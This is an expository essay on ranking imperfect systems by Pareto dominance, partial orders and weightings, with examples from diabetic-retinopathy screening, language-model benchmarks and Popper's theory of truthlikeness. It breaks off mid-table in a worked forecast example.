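# Ranking imperfect systems by dominance: partial orders, stochastic dominance and incomparable pairs

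## Systems with different errors, and what an order is

Ranking by dominance is a cautious way to compare systems that make more than one kind of error. One system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every kind of error and better on at least one. If each system has some advantage over the other, the pair stays unranked. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and engineer, and is now used in engineering design, medical testing and the evaluation of AI models. The usual alternative is a league table, which combines all the errors into one number and ranks every system by it.

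The two methods diverge because imperfect systems seldom fail in the same way. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024) tested two commercial programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on eye images of 758 patients in Poland. Of these patients, 142 had disease serious enough for referral to a specialist. IDx-DR missed one of them and RetCAD missed 15. Among the other 616 patients, IDx-DR raised 191 false alarms and RetCAD raised 32. These counts alone do not show a buyer which program is better.

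Language models show the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from October 2026, each model has an accuracy (the share of all questions it answers correctly) and a hallucination rate (of the questions it fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A third model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the highest net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, higher than Argon's, so Carbon must also be more accurate than Argon to have a higher net score. Each of the three models therefore beats each of the others on one of the two measures, but the net score still ranks them in a single order.

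In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe a testbed at the software consultancy EPAM Systems that stores separate measurements for each language model and computes which models no other model beats outright. They assume that a team has already used a general leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but they argue that a general score may not carry over to a particular job. One configuration change improved a model's classification of users' intents by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points on another and had no effect on a third.

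### Error dimensions and error profiles

An *error dimension* is one kind of failure that evaluators measure separately, such as missed cases. An *error profile* is the list of a system's scores on all the error dimensions. In the Polish study, IDx-DR's profile is (0.7, 31.0) and RetCAD's is (10.6, 5.2), where the first number is the rate of missed cases and the second is the rate of false alarms, both in percent.

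Systems that write text need at least one more dimension, because they can assert things the input doesn't support. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* covers five AI systems that write reports on chest X-rays, and it marks missed findings, false findings and hallucinations. One image, of a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort, showed fluid around the left lung and an enlarged heart. AIRead and MedVersa described both findings correctly, but MedVersa also reported a pneumothorax (air around the lung) that was not there. Lingshu missed at least some of the findings and added comparison statements of the kind a radiologist writes when an earlier image is available.

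Two profiles are only worth comparing if they record the same failures on the same task. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* tabulates two studies. In one, clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and hallucinations in 2 of 100. In the other, clinical notes by a small model built on Llama 3 had omissions in 6 of 50 notes and an invented fact in 1 of 50. In percent, the profiles are (25, 2) and (12, 2). The small model's rates are no higher on either count, but this does not show that it is at least as good, because summaries and notes are different tasks and the two research teams judged different documents.

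### Four screening systems

Suppose that four systems, A, B, C and D, screen the same patients for a disease. Each reads a patient's scan, decides whether to raise an alarm and writes a short report. Evaluators measure each system on three error dimensions, where lower is better: the share of diseased patients it passes as healthy, the share of healthy patients it flags, and the share of statements in its reports that the scan does not support.

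| System | Missed cases (%) | False alarms (%) | Unsupported statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 6 |

One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every error dimension and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, because their errors of (4, 12, 3) and (6, 8, 3) are lower on every dimension than C's (7, 13, 4).

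The four systems form six pairs, and the other four pairs are *incomparable*, meaning that neither system dominates the other and their profiles are not equal. A misses fewer cases than B but raises more false alarms, and the two score equally on unsupported statements. A is better than D on missed cases and unsupported statements but worse on false alarms. B is better than D on false alarms and unsupported statements but misses more cases.

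Neither C nor D dominates the other. D misses fewer cases than C (5% against 7%) and raises fewer false alarms (9% against 13%), but 6% of its statements lack support, against 4% of C's. Being worse on one dimension rules out dominance, however large the advantages on the others. This pair is the most likely to bother readers, because many would quickly call D the better system.

Incomparability depends on the measured profiles, so two systems that are incomparable in one dataset may be comparable in another. When Grzybowski and colleagues looked only at the 320 patients whom Polish specialists had graded, both programs caught every case that needed referral. RetCAD raised false alarms on 8.3% of the remaining patients and IDx-DR on 30.6%, so RetCAD dominates in that group. The group included only 25 cases that needed referral, which is weak evidence that the programs are equally good at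 catching them.

### Preorders, partial orders and total orders

Mathematicians have several terms for comparisons that may leave some pairs unranked. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) starts with the *preorder*, a relation such as "at least as good as" that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that everything is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Not every comparison is transitive. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) gives the example of a sports tournament, where team X can beat team Y and team Y can beat team Z without X beating Z.

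The relation "at least as old as", with ages in whole years, is a preorder. Two different people who are both forty *tie*, because each is at least as old as the other. A *partial order* is a preorder in which two things can tie only if they are identical, a property called antisymmetry. For example, "contains everything on" is a partial order on shopping lists, because two lists that each contain everything on the other are the same list. A list with bread and milk contains everything on a list with only bread. A list with only bread and a list with only milk are incomparable, because neither contains everything on the other.

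A *total order* is a partial order in which every pair is comparable. Whole numbers ordered by size form one, and so does a leaderboard without ties. Emmerich and Deutz report that four distinct items can be partially ordered in 219 ways, only 24 of which are total orders.

Whether dominance gives a preorder or a partial order depends on what it compares. Suppose a fifth system, E, has the same profile as B, (6, 8, 3). B and E then tie but are still different systems, so "dominates or equals" is only a preorder on systems. It is a partial order on profiles, because (6, 8, 3) is one profile however many systems share it. The distinction has no effect on A, B, C and D, whose profiles all differ.

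Treating incomparable pairs as ties can give two systems the same rank even though one dominates the other. Among the four screening systems, A and D are incomparable, and so are D and C. If each pair shared a rank, A and C would have the same rank, although A dominates C.

Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi (2024), in *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data*, met the same difficulty when ranking programs by speed. They timed ten programs that solve the same statistical problem, running each ten times. They called one program faster than another only if the middle halves of their running times did not overlap. These ranges overlapped for programs 1 and 3, and for programs 3 and 4, but program 1 was faster than program 4. In a smaller simulated example with four programs, they found three different rankings with ties, each with a reasonable argument for it. Their incomparable pairs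 come from noise and those among the screening systems come from opposed errors, but in both cases a unique ranking with ties exists only if incomparability is transitive.

How often real outputs form each kind of order depends on the data. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) looks at groups of eight responses to coding tasks, with the outcome of each test as a separate dimension. A group can consist entirely of ties, differ with no response dominating another, form a ranking with ties, or form a partial order with at least one incomparable pair. Groups that differed without any dominance made up at most about 1% of the total in every dataset and at every stage of training. Pass-or-fail tests probably help keep such groups rare, since a program that passes every test dominates any program that fails one. When systems are compared on error rates, only a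 system that makes no errors is guaranteed to dominate in this way.

### The front, the diagram and the extensions

The *Pareto front* is the set of systems that no other system in the comparison dominates. Among the four screening systems, it consists of A, B and D. D belongs to it even though D dominates none of the other systems.

Whether a system belongs to the front depends on which other systems it is compared with. In a car example from Emmerich and Deutz, a buyer wants a low price and a high top speed. The choices are a Beetle (€3,000 and 120 km/h), a BMW (€50,000 and 210 km/h), a Lincoln (€60,000 and 130 km/h) and a Ferrari (€100,000 and 232 km/h). The BMW dominates the Lincoln, and the other three cars form the front. If the buyer then rules out the BMW because it is silver, the Lincoln joins the front, although its price and speed have not changed.

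The scores need not share a unit or even a direction. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) compares AI models that outline bones and muscles on CT scans, using two measures where higher is better and one distance where lower is better. Its definition of the Pareto front gives each measure its own direction and does not add the measures together.

A front can include most of the systems being compared. In 2025 Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested eight commercial eye-screening systems on the same 1.2 million images from north-east London. On missed cases and false alarms, one system dominates the other in only five of the 28 pairs. EyeArt dominates Eyecheckup and Artelus, OphtAI also dominates Artelus, and Remidio and MONA each dominate Retmarker. That leaves five systems on the front, and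 their error rates differ widely. NEC missed 1.3% of the cases of disease that needed referral but flagged 69.5% of the people without such disease, while MONA missed 15.8% and flagged 13.5%.

These figures leave out patients whose images the human graders could not grade. If such patients count as cases a system should flag, NEC's detection rate falls below EyeArt's, so EyeArt dominates NEC and NEC leaves the front.

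A *Hasse diagram* is a drawing of a partial order. Each system is a point, and a downward path from one point to another means that the upper system ranks above the lower. For the screening systems, A and B are side by side at the top, with a line from each down to C. D has no lines, and its height on the page means nothing. The diagram omits every line that the reader can infer from the others. If a further system had the profile (8, 14, 5), its only line would run up to C. A and B dominate it too, but the paths through C already show that.

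A *linear extension* is a total order that agrees with every comparison in a given partial order. Every partial order has at least one. Mwafise gives an example with four items, where 1 must come before 2 and 3 must come before 4. Six orders satisfy both conditions: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142 and 3412. The screening systems have eight linear extensions. One is D, A, B, C and another is B, A, C, D, so D can come first or last. The order A, C, B, D is not a linear extension because B dominates C.

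An evaluator with these four profiles must decide whether to publish only two comparisons, that A is better than C and that B is better than C, or a full ranking from first to fourth. The two comparisons leave the other four pairs open. She could produce a full ranking by, for instance, giving each kind of error a weight, but she would need some further ground for choosing between A and B and for placing D.

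## Dominance on every error dimension

An evaluator who publishes only two of the six comparisons among the screening systems needs a reason to omit the other four. The usual reason rests on four premises, which are easier to test with an exact definition of dominance.

Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be the error profile of system X and y the profile of system Y, where d is the number of error dimensions and lower is better. X dominates Y if xᵢ ≤ yᵢ on every dimension i and xᵢ < yᵢ on at least one. *Weak dominance* ("dominates or equals") drops the second condition. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the same definitions for design problems, except that higher scores are better.

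### Four premises

The argument for ranking by dominance alone assumes that:

1. the list of dimensions includes every kind of failure that matters to the choice;
2. less error is always better on each dimension, if the others stay the same;
3. the scores are accurate;
4. nobody knows an exchange rate between the dimensions, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

If the list of error dimensions is complete, less error is better and the scores are accurate, then a system that dominates another is the better one, because it is worse on no dimension and better on at least one. Dominance does not rank two systems when each is better on a different dimension. To rank those, an evaluator has to decide how much of one kind of error is as bad as a given amount of another.

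Evaluators can seldom be sure that they have listed every error dimension. If they had measured only missed cases and false alarms, D would dominate C. Adding a dimension can make two such systems incomparable, but it can't reverse the dominance, because the system that was ahead keeps its advantage on at least one of the original dimensions. A composite score that omits a dimension is no safer than a dominance ranking that omits it.

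One can also doubt that less error is always better. A very low false-alarm rate might do harm if specialists who almost never see a false alarm become careless and start to confirm every alarm. The evaluator can address this by measuring the specialists' mistakes as a further dimension, so that fewer false alarms are again better when all else is equal. The premise that less error is better concerns only the direction of each scale. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) point out in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that dominance survives any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores on each dimension. For example, squaring every missed-case rate leaves the dominance relation unchanged but can change a ranking by weighted sum.

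The accuracy of the scores is harder to defend. Grynets and colleagues warn that systems can report more success than independent checks confirm. When they tested 216 pieces of migrated database code against a real Oracle database, they could confirm only 108 as correct. A language model that judged such code changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items when it saw them again. This is no reason to prefer a weighted sum, which would use the same faulty scores. But a small error on one dimension can create or destroy dominance, whereas in a weighted sum the other dimensions dilute the error. Dominance based on noisy scores therefore needs a statistical test.

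The last premise, that nobody knows an exchange rate, is the one I would expect most evaluators to dispute.

Equal weights also set an exchange rate between errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. One percentage point of missed cases is then one patient, and one point of false alarms is nine patients, so equal weights on the two rates treat one missed case as exactly as bad as nine false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the disease, the ratio is 1 to 99. Some people defend equal weights as a neutral default. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, an earlier version of the same paper, report that supporters of equal weights admit that the dimensions probably differ in importance, but see no accepted basis for any other choice. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic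 Dominance*, conclude that evaluators should avoid combining scores unless the problem determines how to combine them.

A better objection, and a correct one, is that evaluators usually know something about the relative harm of different errors, even if they can't put a number on it. Few doctors would call a missed case of a serious disease less harmful than a false alarm. This knowledge can let evaluators rank more pairs of systems without choosing a single set of weights.

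### What all weightings share

A weighted sum gives each dimension a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, and scores system X by the total w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. Lower totals are better. Foster and colleagues prove that X weakly dominates Y exactly when X's total is no higher than Y's under every such weighting.

If X weakly dominates Y, then xᵢ ≤ yᵢ on every dimension. Multiplying both sides by a non-negative weight wᵢ keeps the order, so wᵢxᵢ ≤ wᵢyᵢ, and adding these up gives X a total at least as low as Y's. Conversely, suppose that X's total is at least as low under every weighting. Putting all the weight on dimension i makes the totals xᵢ and yᵢ, so xᵢ ≤ yᵢ. This holds for every dimension, so X weakly dominates Y.

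One system thus dominates another when all weightings rank it ahead, and two systems are incomparable when two weightings rank them in opposite orders. A has the profile (4, 12, 3) and B has (6, 8, 3). A's total is lower when w₁ > 2w₂, that is, when one percentage point of missed cases is worse than two points of false alarms. B's total is lower when w₁ < 2w₂.

This equivalence holds for pairs of systems, but a system on the Pareto front may not be best under any weighting. Suppose a system F has the profile (5.5, 11, 3). None of the four screening systems dominates it. But F's total is as low as A's only if w₂ ≥ 1.5w₁, and as low as B's only if w₁ ≥ 6w₂. Both can hold only if missed cases and false alarms have zero weight. An evaluator who tried many weightings and listed the winners would overlook F. She would lose little, since sending half the patients to A and half to B gives an expected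 profile of (5, 10, 3), which dominates F. Such systems are rarer when the dimensions are positively correlated. In the artificial problems of *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012), nearly every solution on the front was best under some weighting once the correlation between dimensions reached 0.9.

### Partial knowledge of the weights

Knowing something about the exchange rate rules out some weightings, and the remaining ones more often rank two systems the same way. Foster and colleagues show that if this knowledge takes the form of linear inequalities, such as w₁ ≥ w₂, the evaluator need only check the corners of the set of allowed weightings, because every other weighting in the set is an average of the corners.

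An evaluator might assume that a point of missed cases is at least as bad as a point of false alarms (w₁ ≥ w₂). The corners of the set of allowed weights put all the weight on missed cases, split it equally between missed cases and false alarms, or put it all on unsupported statements. The evaluator can therefore compare the missed-case rate, the sum of the missed-case and false-alarm rates, and the rate of unsupported statements. These are (5, 14, 6) for D and (6, 14, 3) for B. If the systems wrote no reports, D would rank above B under this assumption, although the two are incomparable without it. With the reports included, D and B remain incomparable because D has a higher rate of unsupported statements, and the assumption makes no other pair among the four systems comparable.

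Stronger assumptions do add comparisons:

| What the evaluator knows, per percentage point | New comparison | Pairs still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A over C, B over C | 4 |
| A miss is at least as bad as a false alarm | none | 4 |
| A miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm | A over B | 3 |
| A miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm | A over D | 2 |
| Also, an unsupported statement is no worse than a miss | D over C | 1 |

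With all of this knowledge, A is first, C is last, and only B and D remain unranked relative to each other. Ranking D above C, which seemed obvious at the start, requires only the assumption about unsupported statements. The ratios refer to percentage points, so they need to be converted to numbers of patients. If 10% of patients have the disease, "three times as bad" means that one missed case is at least as bad as 27 false alarms.

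We might instead know only a minimum and a maximum for each weight. Seth and McGillivray assume that people have agreed on these limits, and use them to test whether countries have improved over time on the Human Development Index, the United Nations' average of health, education and living standards.

Foster and colleagues instead start from a preferred weighting and measure how far one can depart from it. They replace a share ε of the preferred weights with any other weighting, and find the largest ε at which no replacement reverses the comparison. In the 2004 index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on all three dimensions, so it ranks above Sweden under any weighting. Ireland was behind Canada on health, so some weightings reverse its lead once ε exceeds 14.3%. For example, moving 0.05 of weight to health from each of education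 and income would put Canada ahead.

### Benchmarks with a choice of weightings

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets users choose kinds of prompts, weight them and see how a ranking of language models changes. The study used 135,634 votes from LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so the overall ranking already gives those subjects a large weight. Ten people tried the interface, which is enough to show how such a tool might help but not whether it leads to better choices.

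Offering many weightings can help developers learn more about a benchmark's hidden test questions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a benchmark with a hidden test set and a stated family of weightings. Developers submit models one after another, users request any weighting in the family, and the benchmark returns an estimate of the best score so far. With a single weighting, the benchmark needs to release new information only when a model sets a clear record, which limits what developers can learn. With many weightings, far more models can be the best under at least one of them, and each release gives developers more information to exploit.

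Allouah and Duchi prove how much test data this requires in the worst case. For a fixed number of criteria, the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if users may request any weighting, the amount grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, the natural logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

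They also attacked snapshots of four real benchmarks. Each attack took two existing models and generated thousands of routers, each using random rules to choose which model answered each question. One version of the benchmark published the profile of every router that no earlier submission dominated, and the other published only new records on a single score. The attacker then combined the rules that seemed to work into a final router by majority vote. With dominance feedback, this router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95.2% of trials, compared with 48.5% with single-score feedback. These attacks were deliberate, and the researchers leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

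Partial knowledge of the weights can help here too. If users may request only one criterion at a time, the square-root penalty appears only when the number of criteria is comparable to the number of submissions. This restriction prevents users from requesting a mixture of criteria.

### How fast dominance loses power

With each added dimension, the weaker system has another chance to beat the stronger one and make the pair incomparable. If the dimensions are independent and no scores tie, X has a one-in-two chance of beating Y on each dimension and a 1/2^d chance of beating it on all d. Y has the same chance of beating X on all d, so the probability that a random pair is comparable is 2 × 1/2^d = 2^(1−d), as Allmendinger and colleagues derive.

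The front grows accordingly, a problem that Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson studied in 1978. For two dimensions, sort n systems from best to worst on one of them. The system in place i is on the front only if it beats all the systems before it on the other dimension, which has a probability of 1/i. The expected size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 systems. For three dimensions, the system in place i must be on the two-dimensional front of the first i systems. That front has an expected size of Hᵢ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, so the probability is Hᵢ/i. Adding these up for 100 systems gives about 14.3. The same step extends the calculation to more dimensions:

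| Independent dimensions | Chance that a pair is comparable | Expected front among 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 14 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 28 |
| 7 | 1/64 | 73 |

Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were on the front with two dimensions, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty.

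### Correlated scores

Real scores are rarely independent. If systems that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others, more pairs of systems are comparable. *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) relates the number of comparable pairs to Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that two dimensions rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, the comparable share is (1 + τ)/2 with two dimensions and (1 + 3τ)/4 with three, where τ in the second formula is the average over the three pairs of dimensions.

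In the 2004 Human Development Index data, 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs of countries (69.8%) were comparable on all three dimensions. The expected share would be 25% if the dimensions were independent. The observed share corresponds to an average τ of about 0.6.

Scores on AI benchmarks are also strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. If the scores were normally distributed and every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, about 44% of pairs of models would be comparable, with one model ahead on all twelve benchmarks. If the benchmarks were independent, one pair in 2,048 would be comparable.

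Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. A buyer choosing among models released in the same month should therefore expect fewer pairs in which one model dominates the other. Some skills are nearly unrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 15 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge is 0.04.

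Correlation between dimensions helps least in ranking the best systems, which are usually the ones buyers have to choose between. Only four of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries in the Human Development Index were comparable, fewer than would be expected if the dimensions were independent. Selection probably explains much of this, because a country with a weak score on one dimension can reach the top ten only if it is strong on the others.

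Language models show a similar pattern. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined 4,576 models on six benchmarks and found that the six scores carried about as much information as 1.7 independent scores. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96. Yet the scores were more varied among the strongest models than among those just below them, and randomly changing the benchmark weights replaced the top model in 38% of trials. In a selected group of 188 well-known models, six of the 15 correlations between benchmarks were negative.

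Benchmarks for different skills are also a poor guide to errors that trade off against each other. A screening system that raises alarms more readily misses fewer cases but flags more healthy people. Among the eye-screening systems in north-east London, five of the 28 pairs (18%) are comparable, which corresponds to a τ of −0.64. We would expect 50% if the dimensions were independent.

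## Choosing the error dimensions

Screening system A dominates system C on the three overall rates that the evaluators measured, but it might not if they had divided the errors more finely. Suppose that half of the healthy patients are over 60, that A's false-alarm rate of 12% is an average of 8% for younger patients and 16% for older ones, and that C's rate is 13% in both groups. If the false-alarm rate for each age group is a separate dimension, A no longer dominates C, because A has the higher rate for older patients.

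Splitting a dimension in this way can remove dominance but can't create or reverse it, because a system that is at least as good on every part is also at least as good on the total. The finest division therefore gives the fewest comparable pairs.

### Every test case as a dimension

The finest division treats each test case as a dimension, on which a system scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. One system then dominates another exactly when the second makes all of the first's errors and at least one more. This *case-by-case dominance* requires much more than a lower error rate. If 100 of the patients have the disease, A misses four and C misses seven. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that C missed all four of the patients A missed would be about 1 in 112,000.

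The errors of real systems are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two language models both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, and 42% of the time on a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models. The rates expected by chance were 33% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. This suggests that models err for common reasons, but it does not show that one model's errors are a subset of another's, because the measure ignores questions that only one of the two gets wrong.

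*FinGREAT* (2026) counts those questions too. In its test, 44 models matched 483 passages from companies' annual reports with the financial relationships they support. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the most accurate, with 35 errors each. They shared 27 of those errors, and each made eight that the other avoided. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. When two systems make the same number of errors, neither can dominate the other case by case, because their error sets are either identical or each contains an error that the other lacks. A few of the eight may be due to mistakes in the answer key, because pairs of human reviewers chose exactly the same answers for only 70% to 84% of the passages.

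Dominance is more likely between a stronger and a weaker model from the same developer. *EpiLens* (2026), which describes a tool for classifying papers about epidemics, compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the less accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash on 122 papers. Each model did four labelling tasks five times, and a paper counted as an error if the model mislabelled it at least once. The test used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

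| Task | Temperature | Papers only Pro got wrong | Papers only Flash got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Geography | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Type of data | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Type of data | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Access to data | 0 | 11 | 26 |
| Access to data | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| Type of paper | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| Type of paper | 1 | 8 | 19 |

Pro made fewer errors than Flash in all eight comparisons but dominated it in only one. On geography, a single paper prevented dominance, and that paper could be mislabelled, since one person made all the labels. The results also depend on the number of runs, because both models can make new errors in each additional run.

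Two forecasters' errors can be strongly correlated without either forecaster dominating the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if two forecasters' errors follow the same bell curve around zero, each forecaster is closer to the outcome on about half of the questions, at any correlation below 1.

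### Updates that fix some cases and break others

A new version of a model may not dominate the old one case by case, even though its developers set out to improve on it. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested five updates of small open models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 the new version failed at least ten questions that the old one had answered correctly. Google's Gemma 2 scored 35.6 percentage points higher than Gemma 1.1 on school maths problems, yet it failed 32 of the 657 problems that Gemma 1.1 had solved.

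Some of these failures could be chance, because Sheng and Lu took only one answer per question. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 25% of the questions that seemed to change when judged by one answer showed no reliable change over ten. If the same share of Sheng and Lu's broken answers were chance, seven or eight of the ten in even their smallest group would still be real failures.

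Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Cacioli found that 306 questions had reliably improved and 254 had reliably deteriorated. Randomly swapping the version labels can produce that many deteriorations, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the changes is better evidence, because the median change among these 560 questions was nine answers out of ten, which sampling noise could hardly cause.

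The questions came from four subjects. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, while Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and improved in the other three. Each new version dominates its predecessor if overall accuracy is the only dimension, but neither does if each subject is a separate dimension.

### How finely to divide

An error rate is already a composite score. It gives every case the same weight, so it assumes that an error on one case is as bad as an error on any other. Few people would object to this if the cases were patients with the same disease at the same stage, but a law firm would object to counting errors in physics the same as errors in law.

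The choice of dimensions also depends on whether anyone can act on a finer division. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 15 models 200 hard questions. The best model answered 85% correctly, but at least one model was right on 97% of them. The best model therefore doesn't dominate all the others question by question, and a perfect router, which sends each question to a model that can answer it, would gain 12 percentage points over the best model.

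Real routers gained almost nothing. On an easier set of questions, a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. Chen's most successful router captured 9% of that gain, with a margin of error that included zero. Two other routers did worse than using the best model every time. A language model acting as the router sent every question to the best model.

Error dimensions are more useful when they separate groups of cases that users can recognise beforehand, such as legal questions or older patients. If nobody can predict which cases a weaker system will get right and a stronger one will get wrong, those few cases give a buyer little reason to leave the pair unranked. Individual cases matter more when they recur. A company whose staff ask the same hundred questions every week has good reason to check each one before installing an update.

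### Popper's definition

Philosophers of science met a similar problem when they asked which of two false theories is nearer the truth. Karl Popper wanted to explain how science could make progress even if all its theories so far were false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts, he proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if:

- A implies every truth that B implies;
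- B implies every falsehood that A implies;
- A implies a further truth, or B implies a further falsehood.

This is case-by-case dominance with every sentence as a test case. A theory's misses are the true sentences it doesn't imply, and its false alarms are the false sentences it does imply. The definition works well for true theories, which have no false consequences. If one true theory implies everything another does and more, it is closer to the truth.

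It fails for false theories. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give a short version of the proof. Let A and B be false theories. Since A is false, it implies at least one falsehood, f. A could have an advantage over B in two ways:

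1. *A implies a truth, a, that B does not.* Then A also implies "a and f", which is false. B can't imply "a and f", because it would then imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. *B implies a falsehood, g, that A does not.* Then B also implies "if f, then g", which is true because f is false. A can't imply "if f, then g", because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So A lacks a true consequence that B has.

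Each advantage brings a disadvantage with it, so A can't dominate B.

The Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a day that is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" gets one condition wrong, while "cold, dry and still" gets all three wrong. But the better forecast implies the falsehood "it is rainy and cold", which the worse one doesn't imply, so Popper's definition leaves them unranked. Counting consequences doesn't rank them either, because each forecast has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones if equivalent sentences count once.

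According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that a precise definition was unnecessary. For ranking by dominance, the theorem's more useful lesson is that a list of dimensions can be too long. "Rainy and cold" is not a further mistake on top of "cold". A list that includes every logical combination of mistakes makes all false theories incomparable.

### Likeness to the truth

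In one repair, Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner kept Popper's rule but counted only basic statements (such as "it is hot"), their negations, and statements that join these with "or". On the hot, rainy and windy day, their version ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry".

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen instead asked how closely the situation a theory describes resembles the actual one. The simplest version counts the basic traits that a forecast gets wrong. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" has one error, "cold, dry and windy" has two and "cold, dry and still" has three. Dominance on the three traits gives the same order, because each forecast repeats the errors of the one before and adds another.

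Many theories allow more than one possible situation. The forecast "hot", for example, fits four kinds of weather, some closer to the actual weather than others. Hilpinen ranked theories by dominance on two dimensions, the distances from the actual situation to the closest and farthest situations that each theory allows.

But under Hilpinen's rule no false theory ranks above any true one, not even above an empty truth such as "it is hot or it is not". Ilkka Niiniluoto avoided this by averaging the two distances. "Hot, rainy and still" allows only one kind of weather, at a distance of 1. The empty truth allows distances from 0 to 3, which average 1.5, so the false forecast now ranks higher. Averaging requires choosing how much weight to give each dimension, and equal weights are no easier to defend here than for missed cases and false alarms.

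### Miller's reversal

Counting errors by trait requires a list of basic traits, and Miller objected that a different list can reverse the result. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", with three errors. "Cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, minnesotan and arizonan", with one error. The second forecast now dominates the first, reversing the original ranking.

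The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose that two hospital wards will have x = 10 and y = 10 patients tomorrow. Forecast P predicts 11 and 11, and forecast Q predicts 12 and 8. One can describe the same situation by s = x + y and t = x + 2y:

| Quantity | Truth | P's prediction | Q's prediction | P's error | Q's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
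| s = x + y | 20 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| t = x + 2y | 30 | 33 | 28 | 3 | 2 |

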